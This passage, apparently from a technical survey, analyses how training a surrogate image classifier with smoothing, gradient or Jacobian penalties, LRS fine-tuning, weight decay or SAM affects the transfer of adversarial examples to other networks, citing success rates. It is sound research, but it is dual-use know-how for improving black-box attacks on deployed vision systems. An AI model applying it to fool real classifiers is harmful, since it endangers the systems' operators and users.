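Dividing every score by four also divides every slope by four, so the estimate stays the same. Squeezing can make a model more robust only if it reduces the slopes by a larger factor than the score gap, or aligns the slopes of different classes. On MNIST, squeezing without noise did neither well enough to stop PGD from reducing accuracy to zero.

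A CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing and noise kept 52.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for a well-known adversarially trained network. When Shafahi and colleagues increased the attack to 1,000 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.9%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had already concluded in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that squeezing only makes the attacker's search harder. But *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that squeezing also slightly improves robustness to attacks that use no gradients, an improvement that gradient masking cannot explain.

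Shafahi and colleagues crafted their transferred examples on other models and used models trained with logit squeezing only as targets. Whether examples crafted on a squeezed surrogate transfer well is therefore an open question. Because squeezing, like label smoothing, favours equal scores for the wrong classes, a squeezed surrogate would probably share at least some of smoothing's disadvantage.

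### Changing the attack's loss

An attacker who has only a smoothed surrogate can try to restore the lost direction during the attack with temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a number *T* before computing the probabilities. A value below 1 enlarges the remaining differences between wrong classes. Suppose "dog" scores 0.3 above the other eight wrong classes, and the correct class, "cat", scores 4.4 above them. At *T* = 1, "dog" gets 14% of the weight among the wrong classes, and at *T* = 0.3 it gets 25%. At *T* = 0.1 it would get 72%, but the probability for "cat" would then round to 1 in single-precision arithmetic. If the wrong classes' scores are exactly equal, no temperature can separate them.

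A loss on the raw scores avoids the rounding problem. For an untargeted attack, it can be the highest wrong score minus the correct one, which puts all the weight on a single wrong class. On Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, this barely helped by itself, leaving accuracy at 74.1% instead of 74.8%. Changing the starting point helped far more. For a targeted attack, the loss can be the negative of the chosen label's score. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) uses both this loss and cross-entropy as baselines and treats cross-entropy as the weaker one. Its surrogates were trained normally or adversarially, so its results don't show whether a raw-score loss can restore transferability lost through smoothing.

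*Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supplements the usual attack objective with a second one that moves the surrogate's predicted probabilities away from those on the original image. It reports higher transfer rates across several attacks and pairs of models. The gradient of the second objective is zero at the original image, because the two sets of probabilities are identical there, so the label alone determines the first step. That step has a poor direction on a surrogate trained with label smoothing.

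Naseer and colleagues instead guide the attack with a second model that does not mask its gradient. Their smoothed, single-step-trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 kept 74.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but only 34.7% under 20 guided steps. They designed the guided attack to test robustness when the attacker has full access to the model. In a transfer attack, an attacker with such a second model could use it as the surrogate.

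### Calibrated and negatively smoothed surrogates

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be correct on about 90% of the images for which its confidence is 90%. Label smoothing often improves calibration, but calibration itself is unlikely to harm transfer. The usual way to calibrate a finished model is to choose a temperature that fits its confidence to held-out images, which leaves the network's weights and its ranking of the classes unchanged. With two classes, this would not change the direction of the input gradient. With ten, it changes only the relative influence of the wrong classes on that direction. An attack on the difference between two scores would take the same steps before and after calibration.

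Negative smoothing does the opposite of ordinary smoothing. With p = −0.1 and ten classes, the label is 1.1 for the correct class and −0.011 for each other class. The loss then has no minimum, because widening the gap between the correct class's score and the others lowers it without limit. Training therefore needs weight decay or early stopping to keep the scores finite. Such a surrogate would be even more confident than a standard one, but its labels would still give every wrong class the same value.

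Zhang and colleagues tested neither option. They used smoothing values from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 and did not calibrate any surrogate separately. Attacking a standard surrogate before and after temperature calibration would need no retraining and would show how much of smoothing's effect comes from confidence alone.

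## Input-gradient penalties and Jacobian regularization

Input-gradient penalties and Jacobian regularization add a term to the surrogate's training loss and leave its training images and labels unchanged, unlike Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. An input-gradient penalty penalizes large derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Jacobian regularization does the same for derivatives of the class scores. Zhang and colleagues tested both, and transfer success rates rose in all but two of the settings in their main comparison.

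### The two training losses

For *n* training images, the input-gradient penalty gives the loss

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y_i)\|_2\Big]$$

and Jacobian regularization gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\|J(x_i)\|_F\Big]$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one class score changes with one pixel value, and on CIFAR-10 there are 30,720 entries. The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

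Drucker and Le Cun introduced the input-gradient penalty in 1992 to make networks generalize better. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence against adversarial examples. They penalized the squared length of the gradient, which has less effect as the gradient shrinks, while the effect of penalizing the unsquared length stays constant.

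The unsquared penalty is also closely related to adversarial training. To first order, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the length of the gradient. Adversarial training with that budget therefore minimizes roughly the same loss as an input-gradient penalty with λ = ε, if both use the same pixel scale, but the penalized network is not trained on perturbed images.

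### Differentiating twice, and the cost

A training step with the input-gradient penalty begins by running the image through the network and differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels, as a gradient-based attack does. The program then adds the length of that gradient to the loss and differentiates the total with respect to the weights. The second differentiation passes through the first, so the program must keep a record of how it computed the first gradient.

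Training with the penalty works even for ReLU networks, whose scores are piecewise linear in the pixels, because it uses a mixed derivative, the rate at which the slope in the pixels changes with the weights. For a score *wx*, the slope in the pixel *x* is *w*, which depends on the weight. Training requires only the product of the matrix of mixed derivatives with one vector, and an extra backward pass computes this product without building the full matrix.

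In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, training with an input-gradient penalty took slightly more than twice as long per batch as standard training, and adversarial training with single-step examples took nearly three times as long.

The Jacobian takes more computation to obtain exactly, because each class needs its own backward pass. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proposed an early version of the penalty and noted this drawback. Its theory is based on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a small change to the image, but it used the Frobenius norm as a practical substitute. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and with ten classes it is at most √10 times as large.

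Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, removed most of the cost with a random projection. For *C* classes,

$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|v^{\top}J\|_2^2\big]$$

where *v* is a random vector of length 1 with one entry per class. The program draws one such vector, computes the weighted sum of scores *v*·*z*, differentiates that single number with respect to the pixels, and multiplies the squared length of the result by *C*. A single draw gives a rough estimate for one image, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. With batches of 100 images, one draw per image produced a model nearly identical to one trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

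*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had also found that a random projection does not reduce accuracy, and that penalizing the slopes of the scores works better than penalizing the slopes of the probabilities. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) still uses this method. It draws its random vectors in the space of class scores so that the program can reuse the forward pass it has already made. Random vectors in pixel space would require another forward pass.

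### From small score slopes to a small loss gradient

Jacobian regularization does not mention the loss gradient, but it limits it. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L=J^{\top}(s-y)$$

where *s* holds the predicted probabilities and *y* the label. The entry of *s* − *y* for the correct class *t* is −(1 − $s_t$), and the other entries are positive and add up to 1 − $s_t$. The whole vector is therefore no longer than √2(1 − $s_t$), which gives

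$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2\le\sqrt2\,(1-s_t)\,\|J\|_F$$

When a model assigns 99% probability to the correct class, the norm of its loss gradient is at most 0.014 times the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss gradient approaches zero as the Jacobian does.

A small loss gradient does not imply a small Jacobian, because high confidence also makes the loss gradient small. If a two-class network is 99% confident, doubling all its scores doubles the Jacobian but raises the confidence to 99.99% and makes the loss gradient about 49 times smaller. A network could in principle lower its input-gradient penalty this way without becoming harder to fool. Ross and Doshi-Velez found no sign of this in their penalized networks, which gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did.

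### From a small gradient to small curvature

Smoothness concerns curvature, and neither penalty contains a second derivative with respect to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues connect the two through the chain

$$\sigma(\nabla_x^2L)\le\|\nabla_x^2L\|_F\approx\|\nabla_xL\,\nabla_xL^{\top}\|_F\le\|\nabla_xL\|_2^2$$

where σ is the dominant eigenvalue. The inequalities are sound, but the approximation in the middle replaces the Hessian with the product of the gradient and itself. In a ReLU network this would be exact on average if one drew the labels at random from the network's own predictions. For the correct label it can be far off.

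Two classes are enough to show how far. Let *d* be the gradient of the difference between the two scores, with length 1, and let *s* be the probability on the correct class. The squared length of the loss gradient is then (1 − *s*)², while the curvature along *d* is *s*(1 − *s*):

| Confidence in the correct class | Squared gradient length | Actual curvature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
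| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 99.99% | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |

The approximation is worst at the images a trained network is most confident about, and these are most of the images. It is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' argument about adversarial training, in which each training image lies at a local minimum of the loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum regardless of the curvature, so an input-gradient penalty would have nothing to reduce.

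Jacobian regularization has a firmer basis. In a ReLU network, away from the jumps in slope, the Hessian of the cross-entropy equals

$$\nabla_x^2L=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)-ss^{\top}\big)J$$

and no eigenvalue of the matrix in the middle exceeds ½. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore at most ½‖*J*‖²_F, at any confidence. This matters for an attack, because PGD carries the image from high confidence towards the decision boundary, where curvature peaks. A network that has a small loss gradient only because it is confident can look smooth at the clean image and bend sharply a few steps later. If the score slopes stay small along the way, the curvature must stay small too.

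Even this guarantee holds only where the gradients are small, and training enforces that only at the training images. In Yang and colleagues' ensemble experiment, a penalty applied only at those images gave much less robustness than one that covered a neighbourhood around each image.

The evidence for the input-gradient penalty is therefore empirical. Zhang and colleagues computed the dominant eigenvalue for each surrogate, and both penalties clearly lowered it, with little variation between random seeds. Stronger penalties generally lowered it further. Both penalties also produced smoother surrogates than the study's two weight-regularization methods, especially on CIFAR-10.

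### Transfer from penalized surrogates

The first hint that such penalties help an attacker came from work on defence. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a small convolutional network on each of three datasets of digits or letters, both without a defence and with each of three defences, including an input-gradient penalty. They then tested each version on adversarial examples made with the others. Single-step examples from the penalized network fooled the other networks about as well as they fooled the penalized network itself, and Ross and Doshi-Velez remarked that the penalty might therefore also be useful for attack. However, all their networks shared one architecture, which makes transfer easier.

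Their small study with 11 people also suggests a reason. They showed participants images that an attack had altered until the network classified them as a chosen wrong digit. On MNIST, participants also found the wrong digit most plausible for 16.4% of the examples from a penalized network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. If following the penalized network's gradient changes parts of the image that matter to people, those changes may well matter to other classifiers too. At budgets that large, though, some of the "successes" are images that have become a different digit.

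Zhang and colleagues tested transfer to different architectures and at smaller perturbation budgets. The table gives accuracy and transfer success rates at 8/255, in percent. The error bars on the success rates are over three random seeds. The target is ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 and VGG16 for ImageNette.

| Measure | Standard | Input-gradient penalty | Jacobian regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.4 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
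| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 79.9 ± 3.4 | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 39.4 ± 4.9 | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 75.2 ± 3.9 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.7 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| ImageNette, untargeted | 28.7 ± 1.1 | 62.5 ± 14.3 | 68.5 ± 2.1 |
| ImageNette, targeted | 10.4 ± 0.8 | 33.6 ± 13.4 | 41.4 ± 5.2 |

These gains are about as large as those from doubling the perturbation budget. With either penalty, untargeted attacks at 8/255 fooled seven of the eight targets more often than the baseline did at 16/255. The exception was DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, where the baseline's success rate at 16/255 was already 98.6%.

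Both methods also improve transfer when AutoAttack replaces PGD. At 8/255, the transfer success rate against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 rose from 62.9% to 85.9% with the input-gradient penalty and to 78.9% with Jacobian regularization. Against VGG16 on ImageNette, it rose from 27.4% to 60.7% with the input-gradient penalty and to 67.3% with Jacobian regularization.

On CIFAR-10, the input-gradient penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which is nearly 30% more errors, while Jacobian regularization did not measurably lower it. Both lowered accuracy by about half a point on ImageNette. Each result comes from one seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

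A more practical drawback of the input-gradient penalty is that its results vary widely between seeds on ImageNette. With an error bar of 14.3 points against VGG16, an attacker who trains only one surrogate could get one that is much better or much worse than average. The error bars against the other three targets range from 9.0 to 16.4 points, while those for Jacobian regularization range from 0.2 to 5.6. One possible cause is that training can shrink the loss gradient either by flattening the network's scores or by making the network more confident, and the mixture of the two may differ between seeds.

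### The exception at the smallest budget

At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the two penalties behave very differently. The untargeted rates, in percent, were:

| Target | Standard | Input-gradient penalty | Jacobian regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.3 | 55.6 | 65.8 |
| InceptionV3 | 53.6 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| ResNet50 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 74.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.7 | 63.7 | 84.1 |

Against DenseNet121, the input-gradient penalty lowered the rate by 7.0 points, well outside the error bars of about 2 points. The targeted rate also fell, from 34.9% to 28.8%. These are the only two settings in which either penalty did worse than the baseline. The rate under AutoAttack fell from 58.6% to 54.4%, but the error bars are too wide to confirm the drop.

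Gradient similarity partly explains why Jacobian regularization does better than the input-gradient penalty at a small budget. Jacobian regularization raised the average cosine similarity with the gradients of a standard VGG16 target by 0.044, while the input-gradient penalty lowered it by 0.002. The surrogate with the better initial direction should have the advantage when the budget is small. At 16/255, where smoothness should matter more, the input-gradient penalty did slightly better in untargeted attacks on all four targets.

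The shifted-data hypothesis is consistent with the first of these figures, since the penalty does not change the data and similarity hardly changed. It does not predict the rise with Jacobian regularization. Perhaps that penalty mainly removes slopes specific to the surrogate, while the cross-entropy preserves the slopes that any accurate classifier needs. Making the part of the surrogate's gradient that the target does not share about a quarter shorter would be enough to raise the cosine from 0.141 to 0.185.

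The similarity to VGG16 cannot by itself explain the loss against DenseNet121, because the input-gradient penalty raised the rate against VGG16 by 13.3 points with almost the same cosine. The baseline's rates differ by 28 points between targets, but the input-gradient surrogate's differ by only 8, which suggests another explanation. The penalty makes the surrogate itself harder to fool, and if PGD at 4/255 failed to fool it on a sizeable share of images, that would limit the success rate on every target. Alternatively, the standard ResNet18 may share quirks with DenseNet121 that the penalty removes. Zhang and colleagues report only how the rate at which PGD fooled the surrogates correlates with transfer, not the rate itself, and the correlation can't separate these explanations.

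### Penalty strength

Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates at five strengths of each penalty. On CIFAR-10, λ ran from 0.1 to 1 for the input-gradient penalty and from 0.00001 to 0.1 for Jacobian regularization. The success rates above are for surrogates trained with λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, respectively, so the Jacobian surrogate had the second-weakest penalty in a 10,000-fold range. Its advantage in similarity might shrink at higher strengths, and the comparison at 4/255 could change with a weaker input-gradient penalty.

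Transfer success probably peaks at some value of λ and then falls. The link to adversarial training suggests this, since adversarial training improves a surrogate only when the perturbations are small. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that stronger penalties gave smaller gradients and more resistance to single-step attacks, but training took longer to reach high accuracy, and the most heavily penalized networks did no better on clean images than on adversarial ones. They measured robustness at these penalty strengths but did not test how well each network served as a surrogate.

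### LRS: fine-tuning a finished surrogate

Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023) apply such penalties to an already trained model in *LRS* (Lipschitz Regularized Surrogate). A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, so a small constant means the output can't change quickly. Wu et al. argue that if the surrogate's loss changes slowly around an adversarial example, a slightly different model is also likely to have a high loss there.

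The method has three versions. LRS-1 penalizes the squared length of the input gradient, LRS-2 penalizes the squared size of the Hessian, and LRS-F uses both. LRS-2 thus aims directly at the curvature that the other penalties reach only indirectly. For each batch, the LRS-1 program:

1. computes the input gradient *g* of each image and keeps its signs, *d* = sign(*g*);
2. moves the image a short distance along them, to *z* = *x* + *hd*;
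3. adds the penalty λ(*L*(*z*) − *L*(*x*))²/*h*² to the ordinary loss;
4. updates the weights.

The LRS-1 penalty contains two losses and no gradient, so the program doesn't have to differentiate twice. It does for LRS-2, which compares the input gradients at *x* and *z* instead of the losses. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with one V100 GPU took about two minutes per pass over the data for LRS-1 and five for LRS-2. Wu and colleagues found that ten passes were enough.

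Because of the shortcut, LRS-1 penalizes the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient instead of the Euclidean length in its formula. A step along the gradient's signs raises the loss, to first order, by *h* times that sum. For a gradient with normally distributed entries, the squared sum is about 2,000 times the squared length on CIFAR-10 and 96,000 times on ImageNet, so LRS-1's λ of 5 is not comparable with the strengths that Zhang and colleagues used. The substitution probably does no harm, because the sum determines how much an attacker gains from a small step under a per-pixel budget.

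LRS-2 departs further from its formula. On ImageNet, its step size *h* was 1.5, while Wu and colleagues give the pixel scale as 0 to 1. Unless they applied the step after the usual normalization, it pushes every pixel value with a nonzero gradient outside the valid range. The penalty is then a poor measure of local curvature, because it compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a point that is not a valid image.

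#### Measured slopes and success rates

To check the effect, Wu and colleagues searched around each test image for the point where the model's output changed most relative to the distance from the image, then averaged these ratios over the images. The table gives this empirical Lipschitz constant and the average success rates of PGD, in percent. The CIFAR-10 surrogate is a DenseNet with five targets, and the ImageNet surrogate is a ResNet-50 with ten.

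| Surrogate | Constant, CIFAR-10 | Constant, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.53 | 976.59 | 38.8 | 64.9 | 27.7 |
| LRS-1 | 0.79 | 57.62 | 58.9 | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| LRS-2 | 0.67 | 53.21 | 64.4 | 93.7 | 66.9 |
| LRS-F | 0.59 | 49.64 | 68.9 | 95.5 | 69.6 |

The constant fell 17- to 20-fold on ImageNet and 7- to 9-fold on CIFAR-10. It measures how fast the outputs change, so it is closer to the size of the Jacobian than to smoothness. Shrinking all the scores by a common factor would also lower it without changing any decisions. Wu and colleagues did not measure gradient similarity, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the fine-tuned surrogates' gradients also point in a better direction.

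Most of the improvement comes with the first-order penalty. On ImageNet, LRS-1 added 36 points to the baseline, and switching to LRS-2 added 3 more. LRS-1 slightly outperformed ILA++, which averaged 62.9% and was the best of the six attacks that Wu and colleagues ran on the unmodified ResNet-50. Against six defended ImageNet targets at 16/255, LRS-F raised PGD's average from 3.9% to 31.4%.

Wu and colleagues also varied λ and *h* on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the gains persisted over a fairly wide range of both. A larger *h* extends the penalty over a larger neighbourhood, but if *h* is too large, the difference becomes a poor estimate of the derivative. The tests include λ = 0, but Wu and colleagues do not say whether that surrogate also went through ten passes of fine-tuning. If it did not, some of the gain could come from the extra training. They report no error bars, though improvements of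 20 to 40 points are unlikely to be chance. They also do not report the accuracy of the fine-tuned surrogates.

#### Adding other attack methods

Attacks that average gradients over altered copies of the image might help less when the surrogate's gradient is steadier. *The Scissors Effect* reports an extreme case, in which random resizing lowers transfer from adversarially trained surrogates. It argues that resizing displaces the gradient on any surrogate, while averaging helps only where the gradient is noisy, and these surrogates have little noise left to remove. To decide whether to use resizing, it proposes measuring local gradient consistency on the clean image, which takes little compute.

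LRS surrogates did not behave this way with two other operations. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, an attack designed to work on shifted copies of the image added 3.1 points to PGD's average with the original DenseNet and 6.9 with the LRS-F version. Admix added 10.6 and 11.8 points, respectively. These operations differ from resizing, and the LRS surrogates were far from robust, since PGD at 4/255 still fooled the LRS-F model itself on 99.9% of images. An attacker with a penalized surrogate would benefit from testing resizing on their own models before relying on it.

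## Weight decay and other regularization of the weights

Weight decay, which most training recipes include, can change a classifier's slopes with respect to the pixels only indirectly, through the weights, whereas Jacobian regularization and input-gradient penalties act on those slopes directly. In small models, stronger regularization of the weights makes better surrogates. In modern networks, the clearest gains come from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and the effect of weight decay is much less certain.

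### Weight decay in the update rule

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network in small steps, each based on a random batch of images. With weight decay, one step is

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t)$$

where *w* holds the weights, η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Each step shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ and then moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. With plain SGD, this is the same as adding (λ/2)‖*w*‖² to the loss. The two differ for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient and would rescale the penalty's gradient along with it.

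A typical CIFAR-10 recipe has a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.0005, so weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.005% per step. A pass over 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, which together shrink the weights by about 2%. Momentum of 0.9 makes the shrinking about ten times as fast, or 18% per pass. The gradient of the loss makes the weights larger again, and their overall size settles where the two effects balance.

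### From the weights to the input gradient

In a ReLU network without biases or normalization layers, multiplying every layer's weights by 0.95 multiplies the class scores by 0.95 once per layer. With 16 layers, the scores and their gradients with respect to the input shrink to 44% of their original size. This uniform shrinking does little for an attacker, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient.

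In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of weight decay on the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the pixels. With SGD, weight decay halved the Jacobian's Frobenius norm in a VGG16 (the squared norm fell from 564 to 142) and reduced it by 38% in a ResNet32 (from 2,765 to 1,074 squared). With K-FAC, an optimizer that also uses curvature, the ResNet32's norm fell by 83%. They prove that for a linear network with suitably scaled inputs, weight decay under K-FAC amounts to a penalty on this Jacobian. The proof does not cover SGD, which attackers are more likely to use, and the measurements do not show whether the gradients changed direction.

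Most modern image classifiers contain batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. Halving the layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged, so weight decay can't flatten the network by shrinking them. Weight decay still changes training, because a step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one. The effective learning rate is roughly η/‖*w*‖², where η is the nominal learning rate, so halving the weights quadruples it.

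Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether this explains the gain in accuracy. They trained a ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, but after every pass through the training data they rescaled each layer's weights to the size they had in a network trained with weight decay. Each rescaling left the predictions unchanged, but training this way removed almost all of the accuracy gap between the two networks. For a surrogate with batch normalization, changing λ therefore largely amounts to changing the learning rate.

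#### Learning rate times weight decay

A higher learning rate makes SGD noisier, and D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that this noise is what regularizes the network. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can push the cross-entropy towards zero only by enlarging its scores, which requires ever larger weights. Weight decay stops that growth, so some loss remains on each image, the gradients still differ between batches, and the weights keep fluctuating.

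The jitter is largest in directions that change the scores most. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that, averaged over this jitter, training settles at a stationary point of

$$L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2+\eta\,\sigma_{\eta,\lambda}^2\,\|J_w\|_F^2$$

where σ measures the noise and $J_w$ holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. In a ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet, runs with the same product ηλ had similar test errors and similar values of ‖$J_w$‖. Raising the product lowered ‖$J_w$‖ steadily, while test error was lowest near ηλ = 0.005 and rose on either side.

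These measurements used a running average of the weights at a constant learning rate, but training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end. When D'Angelo and colleagues lowered it on CIFAR-10, the relation between the initial learning rate and ‖$J_w$‖ reversed. They suggest that the lower rate changes the noise and thus the objective. A surrogate trained this way may therefore not have the smaller Jacobian that the conjecture predicts.

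The conjecture is also about the wrong Jacobian for an attacker, who needs derivatives with respect to the pixels. A fully connected first layer shows how the two are related. Suppose this layer computes *h* = *Wx*, and let *g* be the gradient of a class score *z* with respect to *h*. The score's gradient is *gx*ᵀ with respect to the layer's weights and *W*ᵀ*g* with respect to the pixels, so

$$\|\nabla_x z\|_2\le\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W z\|_F$$

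If the first layer's weights are not large, a score that is insensitive to them must also be insensitive to the pixels. This limits the length of the input gradient but not its direction or how fast it changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this link with two penalties on the weight gradients and called the resulting gain in smoothness marginal and unstable.

### Stronger regularization in small models

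The best direct evidence that regularizing the weights improves a surrogate comes from models much smaller than a ResNet. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained five kinds of classifier with weak and with strong regularization, choosing settings that gave similar test accuracy. The tasks were telling handwritten eights from nines and detecting malicious Android apps. The table gives the settings for the digits. For support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression, a smaller *C* means stronger regularization. The *p*-values compare the transfer success of the weakly and strongly regularized surrogates.

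| Surrogate | Weak | Strong | *p*, digits | *p*, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | *C* = 100 | *C* = 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | *C* = 100 | *C* = 1 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | *C* = 10 | *C* = 1 | < 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1 | α = 10 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Network with two hidden layers | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0.02 |

Each *p*-value comes from ten repetitions with different random splits of the data, and the test counts only which surrogate did better in each. A value of 0.02 corresponds to nine wins in ten, and a value below 0.01 to ten in ten. The test therefore measures how consistent the advantage was, but not how large. Demontis and colleagues name the clearest cases on the digits at a medium budget, which include the four other models but not the neural network, the only one with weight decay in the strict sense.

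The surrogate and target each trained on a separate set of 5,900 digits. Adversarial examples from surrogates trained on a fifth of that data transferred about as well. The *p*-values for the digits are for a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 on 784 pixels, or about 9/255 per pixel if spread evenly. On the malware task, the attacker could add at most 30 features to an app.

Demontis and colleagues call a model complex if it can fit its training data closely, and they control this through the regularization settings. They then define three quantities that should affect transfer. One is the size of the target's input gradient, and another is the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients. The third describes how much the surrogate's loss at a fixed image depends on the training set *D*:

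$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\left[L_F(x,y)^2\right]-\mathbb{E}_D\left[L_F(x,y)\right]^2$$

In their experiments, strongly regularized surrogates had a lower *V*, and adversarial examples from surrogates with a lower *V* transferred better. Their explanation is that a complex surrogate has a bumpy loss, so the attack stops at a local optimum that another model doesn't have.

Smoothness can't explain the advantage of regularization in the linear models. Their attack maximizes the raw score for the wrong class, and a linear model's score has the same gradient at every image, whatever the value of *C*. Regularization must therefore help by changing the direction of the weight vector, which makes the surrogate's gradient more similar to the target's. As *C* approaches zero, the weight vector of a linear SVM trained on equally many images of each class points along the difference between the two classes'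 average images. Another training set would give almost the same direction, whereas the direction of a weakly regularized SVM depends more on the few images near the boundary.

Adversarial examples from the strongly regularized surrogates also needed larger perturbations to fool a classifier. The input-gradient penalty was similarly weak at the smallest perturbation budget on CIFAR-10.

Based on these results, Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to use strongly regularized surrogates. Zhang and colleagues agree only in part, because adversarial training with large perturbations produces very smooth surrogates whose adversarial examples transfer poorly.

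### Limiting how much each layer can stretch

Weight decay penalizes the sum of a layer's squared weights, but an adversarial perturbation grows fastest along the directions that the layer stretches most. Limiting the weight matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest stretching factor, restricts growth along those directions. In a plain ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the scores can change with the image. A matrix's spectral norm can be much smaller than the square root of its summed squared weights. For a 512-by-512 matrix that only rotates its input, the two values are 1 and 22.6, so weight decay would shrink the matrix even though it stretches nothing.

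In *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Wang and Farnia derive a bound on the gap between an attack's transfer rate on training images and on new ones, which suggests that surrogates that generalize better should transfer better. They also report that limiting the norms of the surrogate's layers improved transfer. However, this constraint also flattens the surrogate's slopes, which is the more likely cause of the improvement, since surrogates trained with mixup or CutMix also generalize better but transfer much worse.

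### SAM and the weight-gradient penalty

SAM's training loss is the highest value of the ordinary loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAM}}(w)=\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(w+v)$$

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the program approximates it with one step uphill. It computes the gradient at *w*, moves a distance ρ along it, computes a second gradient there, and uses the second gradient to update the original weights. Each update therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one.

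The explicit weight-gradient penalty adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss:

$$L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2^2$$

To first order, SAM's loss is *L*(*w*) + ρ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖, so both methods penalize the same gradient. Zhang and colleagues tested each on its own. The table gives untargeted success rates at 8/255, in percent, with error bars over three random seeds:

| Data set | Target | Standard | Weight-gradient penalty | SAM |
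|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 79.9 ± 3.4 | 94.2 ± 1.4 | 97.5 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 71.4 ± 3.5 | 87.1 ± 5.3 | 94.1 ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV3 | 80.1 ± 3.2 | 87.9 ± 4.7 | 97.1 ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 93.0 ± 1.2 | 92.8 ± 5.3 | 99.6 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNette | VGG16 | 28.7 ± 1.1 | 33.3 ± 9.9 | 58.7 ± 2.7 |
| ImageNette | DenseNet121 | 42.7 ± 3.5 | 51.1 ± 8.7 | 72.8 ± 2.0 |
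| ImageNette | MobileNetV2 | 18.3 ± 0.7 | 20.7 ± 3.7 | 42.3 ± 1.1 |
| ImageNette | Xception | 18.5 ± 1.3 | 20.5 ± 3.3 | 34.7 ± 1.7 |

SAM improved transfer against every target, and its results hardly varied between seeds. The weight-gradient penalty clearly helped against ResNet50 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, but its gains on ImageNette were within the error bars. In targeted attacks on DenseNet121 with CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the success rate from 68.8% to 55.0%, with an error bar of 15 points, while SAM raised it to 94.0%.

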